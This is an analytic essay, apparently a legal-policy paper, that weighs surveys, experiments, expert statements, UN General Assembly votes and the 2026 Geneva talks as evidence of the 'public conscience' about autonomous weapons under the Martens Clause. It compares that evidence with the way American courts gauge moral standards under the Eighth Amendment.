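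Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that works on technology and national security, asked Americans whether the United States should develop AI-enabled autonomous weapons. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports that 39 percent were in favor and 48 percent opposed. When the question supposed that other nations had developed them first, 53 percent were in favor and 32 percent opposed. The headline of Axios' article, *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), names China, but Vigers and Lall describe the question as being about other nations in general.

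The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation seemed to get the opposite result at about the same time. Its researchers gave 1,202 Americans a briefing and the best arguments on each side, after experts from both sides had checked the material. Between 60 and 64 percent found the arguments against a treaty convincing, including the argument that autonomous weapons might reduce civilian casualties. Even so, 74 percent wanted the United States to work for a treaty banning the weapons and creating an agency to enforce the ban, according to the program's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The share had been 81 percent in 2024.

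The two results are compatible. A treaty would also bind America's rivals, so someone who would want the United States to build the weapons if other countries had them can still support banning them everywhere. The Maryland survey comes closest to measuring informed opinion, although its respondents came from online panels that anyone could join and only 7.9 percent of those invited took part.

Two more American polls date from early 2026, during a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that commissioned one of the polls, the Pentagon had barred Anthropic's model because the company refused to let the military use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. In the group's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 73 percent supported requiring a human operator to approve lethal force. But only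 57 percent rejected the idea that AI weapons should "ever" decide on their own to take a life, and 29 percent accepted it. The second question began "Do you believe", but the answers ran from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", so some people may have picked the wrong end of the scale.

The other poll offered a middle option that the rest lacked. According to ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, 49 percent of Americans supported researching AI-controlled weapons without deploying them, and 21 percent favored deployment. People who chose the middle option might well tell Gallup that they support developing the weapons and tell Ipsos that they oppose using them.

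*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the broadest recent survey. In January 2026, Ipsos questioned 1,000 people for the paper in each of nine countries, including China, Germany, Taiwan and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". In every country, they gave the lowest rating to a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

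Only the British average, 3.89, was below 4, the midpoint of the scale from 1 to 7, and it was only slightly below. The article also gives the midpoint as 3.5, which does not fit such a scale. The researchers had described a "defense system", and they expect that an offensive weapon would have met stronger moral opposition.

The researchers measured moral conviction separately by asking, for example, whether machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. People who agreed tended to rate the autonomous system lower, but a belief that AI benefits society in general predicted the ratings about four times as strongly. The ratings therefore seem to reflect people's feelings about technology more than their views on killing, which would make them weaker evidence of conscience.

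| Survey | Sponsor or researcher | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2013 | Carpenter | 1,000 Americans | The trend toward using the weapons | 55% opposed |
| Open Roboethics, 2015 | The initiative itself | Over 1,000 people in 54 countries | Developing and using them | 56% opposed |
| Ipsos, January 2017 | Ipsos' monthly international survey | 11,500 people in 25 countries | Using them in war | 56% opposed, 24% not opposed |
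| Ipsos, late 2018 | Human Rights Watch | 18,795 people in 26 countries | Using them in war | 61% opposed, 22% in favor |
| Maryland, July–August 2025 | Program for Public Consultation | 1,202 Americans | A treaty to ban them | 74% in favor of the ban |
| Gallup, 2025 | Special Competitive Studies Project | American adults | The United States developing them | 48% opposed, 39% in favor |
| Ipsos, January 2026 | Jungherr and colleagues | 9,000 people in nine countries | How appropriate a fully autonomous defense system is | Lowest rated of six uses in every country |
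| February 2026 | ITIF | 1,976 Americans | Researching or deploying them | 49% research only, 21% deploy |
| Morning Consult, March 2026 | Americans for Responsible Innovation | 2,200 Americans | Whether they should ever decide alone to kill | 57% no, 29% yes |

### Horowitz's experiment and Carpenter's objections

When Gallup changed its question from developing the weapons to developing them after others had done so, it repeated an experiment from nine years earlier. In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, objected that earlier researchers had asked about autonomous weapons without giving any context. He first asked a group of Americans a question similar to Carpenter's, also without context. Forty-eight percent were opposed, 38 percent in favor and 15 percent unsure, almost exactly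 what Gallup found in 2025.

Horowitz asked other groups similar questions but added a circumstance. When he said that foreign countries or armed groups were developing the weapons, significantly more people wanted the United States to develop them too. When he said that using the weapons would protect American troops, people were much more willing to use them. He also told some respondents that the weapons were more effective than the alternatives, and others that they were not. Support was higher when the weapons seemed more necessary.

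He concluded that public opposition depends on context and that it was therefore "too early" to argue that the weapons violate the Martens Clause because the public opposes them.

Carpenter replied on Duck of Minerva with three objections. She first argued that researchers who want to know what people believe should not prompt them at all, because a leading question can produce almost any answer. She cited Sarah Kreps' finding that polls on drone strikes had inflated support by assuming the strikes were legal and effective.

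She also objected that Horowitz had prompted people in only one direction. He asked them to imagine that the weapons worked well or saved American lives, but never that they malfunctioned or killed civilians, although respondents had raised those fears in her own survey.

Finally, she argued that Horowitz had not measured conscience. Conscience is supposed to restrain people from doing what is useful, so an experiment that offers practical benefits shows only how many people will set their moral views aside. She compared it to asking about torture when a bomb is about to go off. Some people change their minds, but a majority of Americans opposed torture even then. She added that half of his respondents still opposed autonomous weapons after he told them the weapons were necessary and effective. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because he ran separate experiments on developing the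 weapons and on using them, and half is slightly more than the 48 percent who were opposed without any prompting.

In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz (2016) answered that he had claimed only to test whether opinion shifts, not to measure the public conscience. He admitted that he had left out a condition in which autonomous weapons were worse than other weapons, because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed autonomous weapons and he wanted to see how firm their opposition was. He added that unprompted questions have their own problems, since a pacifist will reject autonomous weapons simply because they are weapons. He also saw no reason why a moral judgment should ignore consequences.

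Carpenter's first objection goes too far. People who hear only the words "autonomous weapon" still picture one, much as respondents in the *Atkins* polls had to imagine the defendant. In a later survey, 300 Americans were asked how likely two kinds of drone were to strike the wrong target. Their own estimates averaged 55 percent for an autonomous drone and 37 percent for one with a human pilot. Their unprompted opposition therefore rested partly on a factual belief that may be false. Telling people the true error rate, if anyone knew it, would improve their moral judgment.

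Her second objection is much stronger. The Martens Clause protects the people a weapon may harm, so harm to civilians is the most relevant context, and Horowitz left it out. The protection a weapon gives its users matters less, since a commander could defend poison gas on the same grounds.

People who hear about civilian deaths will not necessarily object more. Carpenter criticized a study of nuclear weapons by Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino for not measuring the effect of civilian casualties, but a reader pointed out that it had. The researchers told people that a nuclear strike on a Syrian laboratory would kill 25,000 civilians and a conventional strike 100, but that the nuclear strike was twice as likely to destroy the target. Thirty-nine percent still preferred the nuclear strike.

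Horowitz's conclusion about the Clause was modest and, within its limits, correct. If conscience dictated that no machine may ever kill a person on its own, people should object to such weapons even when they are useful, and many respondents did not. But he had tested only the effect of American self-interest, so his results could not show whether people would accept the weapons out of concern for the victims.

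### What changes when machines make fewer mistakes

For *Algorithmic Aversion*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked 999 Americans in June 2022 to imagine a United Nations force fighting Boko Haram, an armed Islamist group in Nigeria. The commander wanted to attack a suspected training camp in a village and could send either a drone with a remote pilot or one that chose its own target. All the respondents read that civilians might die by mistake.

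The researchers then randomly divided people into five groups. The control group learned nothing more, and only 7 percent chose the autonomous drone. A second group read that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for fighters. This roughly doubled the odds that people would choose the autonomous drone, which implies that about 13 percent chose it and almost nine in ten still wanted a human pilot.

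The third group read that the piloted drone was slightly more likely to hit civilians, and the odds of choosing the autonomous drone were ten times as high as in the second group. By the same arithmetic, about 60 percent of the third group chose the autonomous drone. The fourth group read that the autonomous drone's advantage was much larger, but its choices did not differ significantly from the third group's. A sizable minority would not choose the autonomous drone no matter how many civilians it might save.

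Telling the last group that the risks were equal and that officers would be held accountable for any unlawful killing of civilians had no significant effect. In a separate survey, 57 percent of Americans thought it harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but those who thought so were no less likely to choose it. The public apparently cares more about who gets hit than about accountability, which is a major concern for lawyers who write about these weapons.

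The researchers also examined dignity, since many opponents of autonomous weapons argue that it is degrading for a machine to decide whether a person dies. People who cared more about dignity were less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but many of them accepted it when it was safer for civilians. In the separate survey, 71 percent of respondents saw no difference in dignity between the two ways of being killed, though 41 percent thought being killed by a computer program was less ethical.

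Most of these Americans, then, preferred a human when the risk to civilians was equal but dropped that preference when the machine was safer. Many critics of autonomous weapons hold the stricter view that a machine must not make the decision even if it makes fewer mistakes. Only a minority of the Americans surveyed seems to share that view.

The pattern also appears outside the United States. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected people in much the same way in all four countries, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference, according to the Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*. Support was higher in China than in the other three countries.

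### A campaign poll and an experiment under cross-examination

Suppose a court had to decide whether autonomous weapons violate the public conscience. Campaigners against them might offer the 2018 Ipsos poll as evidence, and a government that wants to keep them might offer the drone experiment. The table shows how each does on the checks that American trial judges use for survey evidence.

| Check | Ipsos poll for Human Rights Watch | Experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka |
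|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults and older teenagers in 26 countries, nobody over 64 | American adults |
| Sample | Online panels, not fully representative in ten countries | Volunteers from an online platform, with quotas for sex and party |
| Fit with the legal question | Asks about use in war, not about a ban or about right and wrong | Asks which of two drones to send |
| Neutral wording | Begins with a United Nations review of "strategic, legal and moral implications" | Describes the two drones in nearly parallel sentences |
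| "Don't know" | Accepted; 17% were unsure | Researchers analyzed a choice between the two drones |
| Control group | None | Yes, with random assignment |
| Disclosure | Full question and country results, but no response rate | Data and materials open to anyone |
| Sponsor | An organization that campaigns for a ban | A university research program |

The government's lawyer would begin with the ten countries, including China, India, Israel, Russia and Turkey, where Ipsos warned that its samples represented a richer and better connected part of the population. The poll is therefore least representative in several of the countries most likely to build the weapons. The lawyer could also point out that the published results give two different figures, 54 and 48 percent, for the share of opponents who worried that nobody would be accountable.

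The campaigners' best answer would be to stop relying on the 61 percent figure and use only the 16 countries where Ipsos considered its samples nationally representative within the ages covered. Opposition in those countries averaged 63 percent and was above half in all of them except Japan, where 48 percent were opposed and 14 percent were in favor. The question's wording may have added a few points to opposition, but it would need a much larger effect to reverse a gap of that size. A judge who followed the Indiana court in *Saliba* would probably admit the poll and let the other side dispute how much weight it deserves.

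The survey would then prove that in 2018 most people in those 16 countries disliked the idea of using autonomous weapons in war, but not that they thought the weapons wrong in all circumstances, because nobody asked them about particular circumstances.

The experiment would withstand cross-examination better, as long as the government used it only to show that people's choices depend on the risk to civilians. Its volunteers differed from other Americans in education and party, but random assignment spread those differences across the groups, and the experiment in four countries supports the same conclusion. The control group also guards against biased wording, as it does in a trademark survey.

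If the government went further and argued that the public accepts autonomous weapons, the experiment would fail as evidence for the same reason as the poll in *Trainor*. People who had to choose between two drones did not say that either was acceptable. Someone who opposes all drone strikes, or who wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, could still prefer the drone that kills fewer villagers. The poll is less sound as research than the experiment, but it is closer to what the court needs to know.

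### The Moral Machine and a German rule

Lawmakers have already had to decide what to do with a survey about machines that may kill people, in this case self-driving cars. In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad, Iyad Rahwan and colleagues reported results from a website where visitors decided what a self-driving car should do when it could not avoid killing someone. Visitors saw pairs of outcomes, such as the car staying on course and killing one group or swerving and killing another. The groups varied in nine ways, including their number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing the road legally. People from 233 countries and territories made almost 40 million decisions.

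Because the website varied these features at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one mattered. The three strongest preferences were for saving people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare a young character than an old one. This preference was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries that included Japan and Taiwan.

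The participants were volunteers who had come across the website, and most of those who described themselves were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college. Having forty million answers does not correct for this bias. The comparison of features is more reliable than the sample suggests, since the researchers found no demographic group that preferred to save the old over the young. But the exact size of the preference for the young is weak evidence of how strongly the world's population holds it.

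The German government had already received the opposite advice. In June 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. The ninth prohibits, in unavoidable accidents, "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)". It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, although under the rule general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

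Awad and colleagues noted the conflict. They warned that people who find the rules unacceptable may refuse to buy self-driving cars or to tolerate them on the roads, but they did not argue that governments must follow the public's preferences.

The survey's design may partly explain the conflict. Visitors to the website had to choose whom to kill, so those who thought age should not matter could not say so directly. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) offered people the option of treating everyone equally, most took it, preferring cars that ignore age, sex and social status. This suggests that the German rule is close to what people want when they can choose equal treatment. A similar option in the drone experiment, such as sending neither drone, might have changed its results too.

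In 2021 the German parliament amended the Road Traffic Act to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. The law requires a system for avoiding accidents that gives human life the highest priority, as visitors to the website also wanted. If the vehicle cannot avoid endangering one person or another, the system may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics, so a manufacturer cannot lawfully program a car to save a child instead of a pensioner. The law has no express rule on whether the car may endanger one person to save five, although visitors to the website preferred saving more lives about as strongly as they preferred saving the young.

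## Governments, experts and public debate as evidence of the public conscience

The German rule on self-driving cars follows the advice of an expert commission rather than the choices that millions of people made on a website. Campaigners against autonomous weapons also cite experts and governments, in addition to surveys, to show that the public conscience forbids such weapons. If that evidence is good, the weaknesses of the polls matter less.

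### Statements from experts, companies and churches

In *Heed the Call*, its 2018 report on the Martens Clause, Human Rights Watch wrote that the opinions of the public and of governments both show what conscience dictates. It cited the polls, but thought open letters and statements from experts, "who have considered the issue in more depth", reflect conscience even better. It also cited religious leaders, people in the technology industry, and disarmament and human rights groups. They had called autonomous weapons "unconscionable", "unwise" and "unethical".

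This preference for experts resembles Justice Marshall's preference for informed opinion, and it makes sense on factual questions. An engineer who builds image-recognition software knows how it fails, and most survey respondents don't. But whether a machine may decide to kill someone is a moral question, which engineers have no special training to answer.

Open letters also don't show how many experts disagreed, which even a mediocre survey would. Nobody records who read a letter and declined to sign it, so a thousand signatures could come from nearly a whole profession or from a small part of it. Surveying a random sample of roboticists would provide much better evidence.

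The signatories' views on other weapons also matter. Stevens cited religious representatives in *Atkins*, and their agreement was informative because some of them accepted other executions. A disarmament group's opposition to autonomous weapons is weaker evidence, since the group would probably oppose most new weapons.

A company that turns down business, as Anthropic did in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, gives stronger evidence than one that signs a letter, because it loses revenue by refusing. But a company may refuse because it thinks its product is unreliable, and it might change its mind once the product improves.

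Human Rights Watch also cited the positions of governments as evidence. As of July 2018, 26 states supported a preemptive ban on autonomous weapons, and more than 100 wanted some kind of legally binding instrument. Almost every government that spoke at a United Nations meeting that April stressed the need for human control over the use of force. Human Rights Watch called this emerging consensus "effectively equivalent to a ban" on weapons that lack such control, and concluded that the public conscience was strongly against them.

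That is a lot to conclude from 26 states. The governments agreed on a phrase but had not settled what it required. A government can favor human control and mean only that an officer decides when and where to launch a drone that then finds its own targets. Others may want a person to approve every shot.

Human Rights Watch also urged governments to express their opposition "in order further to develop the existing public conscience", and asked experts in private companies to speak out. This is not dishonest, since people's consciences do develop through argument. But when campaigners ask for statements and then cite them as evidence, the number of statements partly measures how well the campaign is going. The new American laws on child rape raise the same difficulty.

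### Votes in the General Assembly

Judge Shahabuddeen wanted authoritative sources for the public conscience and looked to resolutions of the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on a draft in the fall, and the full Assembly votes some weeks later.

The committee adopted the first resolution on autonomous weapons on November 1, 2023 (Stop Killer Robots, *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*). The resolution stressed an "urgent need" to address the concerns these weapons raise. Austria put forward the next one with 27 co-sponsors (Human Rights Watch, *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations*, 2024). The committee adopted another in 2025 (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

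| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 for, 5 against, 8 abstaining | 152 for |
| 2024 | 161 for, 3 against, 13 abstaining | 166 for, 3 against, 15 abstaining |
| 2025 | 156 for, 5 against, 8 abstaining | 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstaining |

According to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 163 states voted in favor, apparently in the committee's fall 2026 vote.

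The majorities are large, but the changes from year to year mean very little. In 2023, votes in favor fell by 12 between the committee and the full Assembly, and in 2025 they rose by eight in less than four weeks. Few governments can have changed their minds that fast, and delegates were probably absent from one vote or the other. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* explains that the total grew from 161 to 166 in 2024 because Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada recorded votes in favor.

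Looking at who did not support the resolutions is more useful. In 2024 Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against, while China, India, Iran, Israel, Türkiye and Ukraine were among the 15 that abstained. Human Rights Watch observed that many of these states have invested heavily in military uses of AI. A year later Burundi, Israel and the United States also voted against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). India and Ukraine no longer abstained.

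The countries that opposed the resolutions or abstained have a larger share of the world's people than of its states. In 2024 there were 18 of them, with about four in ten of the world's people. In 2025 there were 13, with a little over a quarter. The share fell mainly because India was no longer among them.

The American vote shows the risk of assuming that a government's position reflects its citizens' consciences. In 2024 the United States neither opposed the resolution nor abstained. In 2025, under a new president, it voted no. But in the University of Maryland's survey that summer, about three-quarters of Americans wanted a treaty banning the weapons. If a diplomat's vote and a survey of citizens are both evidence of the public conscience, a court would need a reason to prefer one when they conflict, and the Clause does not provide one.

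In the 2025 resolution, the Assembly called on governments to finish a set of elements for a possible instrument, "with a view to future negotiations". A government could support that whether it wanted a total ban, mild rules or just more talks. A vote in favor therefore did not amount to condemnation, and the obscenity polls had much the same flaw.

The International Court of Justice weighed similar evidence in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The General Assembly had repeatedly declared the use of those weapons unlawful. The judges accepted that resolutions, though not binding, can help to prove *opinio juris*, but found that these did not establish it because a substantial number of states had voted against them or abstained. The resolutions on autonomous weapons have met far less opposition, but they do not declare the weapons unlawful, and a court could not infer such a declaration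 from the size of the majority.

### The Geneva talks

Governments have had to be more specific in Geneva, where they discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention is a framework treaty with separate protocols on particular kinds of weapon, and its preamble includes a version of the Martens Clause. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

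In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", so they did not have to agree on whether the result would be a treaty. In September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to start negotiations. A year later more than 70 states held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Dutch foreign minister announced on September 5, 2026, that all 128 parties had agreed on a text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

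By then the pressure for binding rules was considerable. In August the UN and the Red Cross had warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026). In September ministers and UN officials at a forum in New York called for negotiations to begin in November, when the parties would hold a review conference (Future of Life Institute, *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*, 2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked that conference in a video message for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026).

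ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference launch negotiations. Farge's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries backed legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

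What followed illustrates the consensus rule. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording changed over the last two days. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon this had become a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and later an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both had been removed. On November 21 the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, without settling whether it will be legally binding.

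This result is weak evidence of conscience for either side. Under a consensus rule, the final wording shows roughly what the most reluctant government would accept, much as a life sentence may show only what one holdout on a capital jury wanted. The position of the hundred or so countries is better evidence of what governments think, but support has not obviously grown, since Human Rights Watch had already counted more than 100 countries in favor of a binding instrument in 2018.

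Their position is also awkward for the broad reading of the Clause, on which public conscience can itself make a weapon unlawful. If autonomous weapons were already unlawful, a treaty prohibiting them would not be strictly necessary. Campaigners can reply that states often write down existing rules to make them clearer and easier to enforce. The delegates argued about this. Under one draft, the instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". Løvold saw that wording as a way to weaken the text. The wording still presupposes that existing law limits these weapons, though the delegates may have been thinking of familiar rules such as proportionality and not of the public conscience.

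### Whether conscience can forbid a new weapon

Lawyers who have applied the Clause to autonomous weapons disagree about its force. Tyler Evans, in a 2013 article in the *Hofstra Law Review*, called it a "tenuous but discernible threat" to these weapons. The threat is discernible because an appeal to public conscience, read broadly, could rule out a weapon that nobody has built yet. By contrast, to show that a weapon breaks the rules on proportionality or on distinguishing civilians from fighters, a lawyer has to examine how it works and what it does. Evans took the threat seriously enough to suggest how states that want such weapons might protect their interests.

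The Clause can be applied to a weapon before it exists, which appeals to anyone who wants to act early but makes the evidence worse. People have to judge the weapon they imagine, and many Americans seem to imagine it very inaccurately.

Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, argued that autonomous weapons already existed, whereas Evans had assumed they lay in the future. She defined an autonomous weapon as one that can independently select and engage targets, based on information it gathers and limits that people have programmed in advance. Many armed forces already had weapons that met this definition, including Chinese and Russian sea mines that determine when to launch a torpedo and at which target, and Israeli and British missiles that select their targets after launch. Because armed forces were using these weapons "with little to no critique", she concluded that autonomous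 weapons are not inherently unlawful, and she rejected the argument from the Martens Clause along with other legal arguments for a ban.

Her point about existing weapons is strong against anyone who thinks that conscience condemns every machine that selects a target, but it is weaker as evidence that the public approves. Most people have never heard of these mines, so their silence doesn't show that they accept them. Justice Alito made a similar point about the silence of state legislatures in *Kennedy*. Campaigners can also narrow their claim to weapons that target people, which is presumably what most respondents pictured when a pollster said "lethal robots". And the public reaction in 2026 can no longer fairly be called silence, since the critics include a pope and a UN secretary-general.

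Human Rights Watch wanted a lot from the Clause but was cautious about its legal force. It criticized the narrow reading because lawyers normally interpret a text so that every term has some meaning, and "public conscience" has none if it is only another name for custom. It quoted an American military tribunal at Nuremberg that called the dictates of public conscience part of "the legal yardstick" for cases that specific rules do not cover. But it accepted that experts disagree, and noted that in 2018 the ICRC still described a debate over whether the Clause is a binding yardstick or "an ethical guideline". Its minimum claim was that states must consider humanity and conscience when they assess a new weapon.

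Human Rights Watch's main precedent fits that modest claim. In 1995 the parties to the same Geneva convention banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army regularly used them. The Martens Clause came up in the negotiations, and moral revulsion gave governments a reason to agree to the ban, but no court had ruled that the public conscience forbade these lasers.

Crootof's work suggests why the precedent may not be repeated. She listed eight features that make a ban on a weapon more likely to succeed, including that the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, that it does not work well, and that armies have other ways to achieve the same purpose. Only one of the eight, the engagement of campaigners, clearly favored a ban on autonomous weapons. Armies can do without blinding lasers fairly easily, but they would lose much more by giving up drones that keep working when the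 enemy jams their radio links.

### Sparrow's proposal

In *Jus Nascendi, Robotic Weapons and the Martens Clause* (2016), Peter Asaro distinguishes public conscience from public opinion. Sparrow does too, and in his post for the ICRC's blog he tried to describe how one might find the public conscience.

Besides objecting to the sampling and wording of polls, he doubts that enough people know what autonomous weapons are and how armies might use them for the answers to have much moral weight. He also points out that opinion can change radically and fast. If the law followed the latest survey, a lawful weapon might become unlawful within months.

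He thinks that deferring to the majority of experts, such as judges, community leaders and professors, has similar defects and an additional one. The people with the best claim to expertise on the ethics of new weapons tend to be citizens of the powerful countries that develop them, and many are close to the military. Human Rights Watch's experts leaned the other way, since it cited people who had publicly opposed the weapons. Both problems arise because someone has to decide who qualifies as an expert before measuring expert opinion.

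Sparrow's answer comes from theories of deliberative democracy. People who want to convince others in an open debate have to give reasons that others can accept. Personal profit is not such a reason, so the need to persuade pushes them away from narrow self-interest and toward the common good. The more people take part, and the more their perspectives differ, the more confidence we can have in the result. He therefore argues that the dictates of public conscience are the conclusions of "an open and inclusive process of deliberation", held at many levels and in as broad a community as possible. Experts still matter, because courts and universities are among the places where people deliberate, but the wider public has to test what the experts conclude.

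This gives people a better reason than a poll does to obey the public conscience. A bare majority gives a commander no reason to think a weapon is wrong, but a conclusion that has survived years of objections from all sides gives some. Sparrow has argued elsewhere that autonomous weapons would violate the human rights of combatants, but in the post he says he has not tried to show that the public conscience rules them out, and he treats his own arguments as a small contribution.

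Sparrow does not specify how much agreement is enough, or how long it must last, for the process to have produced a conclusion. This would be a problem for a court applying Sparrow's account to autonomous weapons today. Diplomats, lawyers, soldiers, clergy and engineers have argued about these weapons for more than a decade. Most governments want binding rules, several of the most powerful do not, and the public's answers depend on how many civilians the weapons would spare. One lawyer could argue that the deliberation has ended in favor of a ban, except for a few governments with an interest in refusing, while another could argue that it has not ended. The judge would have no way to choose between them.

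The Geneva talks are the closest thing to a worldwide deliberation on the subject, but they fit his description poorly. The parties argued over the final text behind closed doors. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind, and a good argument cannot persuade a delegate in that position. A large share of the world's people also live under governments that restrict public debate. Excluding them would make the process less inclusive, but relying on their governments to report their views would make it less open.

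Deliberation can also leave people further apart, as happened with the students who read mixed evidence about deterrence in 1979. Sparrow's complaint that opinion shifts applies to views formed through deliberation as well. If people object to autonomous weapons because machines make too many mistakes, their considered view should change when the machines improve.

Still, parts of his test are easy to check, such as who took part in a debate, whether they heard the case for the other side, and whether they could speak freely. These checks are enough to reject some claims. On his account, an open letter does not show the public conscience, and neither does an online poll of people who had never thought about the subject.

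Confirming a claim would take more work. Organizers could hold deliberative polls in a dozen countries with different political systems and experience of war, and publish in advance the questions and the level of agreement that would count. If people in India, Brazil, Ukraine and the United States heard the same arguments and most of them rejected the same weapon, a court would have evidence that both sides could examine. If the countries disagreed, Sparrow's theory would not settle whose conclusion was right, and the finding should probably be that the public conscience does not yet dictate anything about the weapon.

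### The two tests side by side

American judges have spent decades trying to determine society's moral standards from outward evidence, and a court applying the Martens Clause would face some of the same problems.

| Question | Eighth Amendment | Martens Clause |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The Supreme Court, whose rulings bind every state | Mostly governments, each judging its own weapons; an international court only if states consent or a UN body asks for an opinion |
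| Whose opinion counts? | That of Americans, though justices disagree on whether to count people or states | Unsettled: the world's people, its governments, its experts, or the outcome of debate |
| What can serve as statutes and verdicts? | State laws, and the sentences of juries and judges | UN votes, treaties and national policies in place of statutes; nothing yet in place of verdicts |
| Does the practice already exist? | Yes, usually for decades and with good records | Partly, depending on the definition |
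| Whom does the rule protect? | People convicted of crimes, from their own government | Civilians and combatants, usually from an enemy's forces |
| How can anyone correct a mistake? | The Court overrules itself, or the country amends the Constitution | States disregard the supposed rule, change what they do, or sign a treaty |

The comparison holds best for counting countries. If the 100 or so countries that wanted binding rules were all parties to the Geneva convention, they made up about 78 percent of its members, well above the 60 percent of American states that forbade the kind of execution at issue in *Atkins*. But many of those countries have no advanced autonomous weapons to give up. Scalia would have left them out, as he left out states without the death penalty. Amar and Amar would presumably have answered that a country can think a weapon is wrong even if it can't build one.

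International law somewhat supports Scalia's view. In a 1969 case about the North Sea seabed, the International Court of Justice held that when a custom forms quickly, the practice behind it must include that of the states whose interests it specially affects. For autonomous weapons, these would surely include the United States, Russia, China and Israel. They might also include the countries where such weapons are most likely to kill people. This is a less familiar way to apply the rule, but it is reasonable because the Clause exists to protect those people.

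The comparison fails because the state laws were binding. A state legislature that exempted people with intellectual disability from the death penalty gave up the power to execute them, whereas a government can vote for a UN resolution and still order autonomous drones for its army. Scalia looked for "operative acts", which in this field are national bans, binding treaties and what armies buy. So far these mostly point in the opposite direction from the UN votes. The Express Tribune reported in September 2026 that countries were already developing and using weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention, though ABC News wrote that armies had not yet deployed independent armed drones widely.

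Jury verdicts have no real counterpart in the debate over autonomous weapons either. Capital jurors hear both sides on a particular crime and then make a decision with consequences. If an international court tried an officer for sending an autonomous weapon into a village, its judges would do something similar, and a series of such judgments would be better evidence of the public conscience than another resolution. But the judges, unlike jurors, would not be ordinary citizens.

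The Martens Clause also has no equivalent to the second step of the American test, which in principle lets the justices refuse to follow a cruel majority. No single body has the authority to do this for the world. Anyone who believes that public conscience differs from majority opinion needs such a step, because otherwise the difference doesn't affect the outcome. Sparrow in effect tries to build this step into the evidence by counting only opinions that have survived debate.

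The rules also differ in whether the people they protect belong to the public whose views count. An American prisoner belongs to the public that judges him, even if he is an unpopular member of it, but a villager under a foreign drone does not belong to the public whose government sent it. Horowitz asked Americans about protecting American troops, and his sample did not include the people on the other side. Ely's objection that majority opinion protects minorities poorly is even stronger when the people at risk cannot vote at all. The General Assembly represents such people somewhat better than a national poll does, because the villager's country and the country that owns the drone each have one vote.

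O'Connor feared that a mistaken ban would stay "frozen into constitutional law", but in international law states are more likely to ignore one. Crootof's history of failed bans includes crossbows, submarines and aerial bombing, all of which states kept using. If a court wrongly declared that the public conscience forbids autonomous weapons, the states that own them would very probably keep using them.

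A mistake in the other direction is harder to repair, because if most people would reject these weapons after careful thought but nobody shows this in the next few years, armies will already have bought and trained with them. Crootof doubts that states will then give up weapons they consider lawful and uniquely effective. The parties in Geneva have until 2028 to agree on an instrument, and any one of them can refuse.
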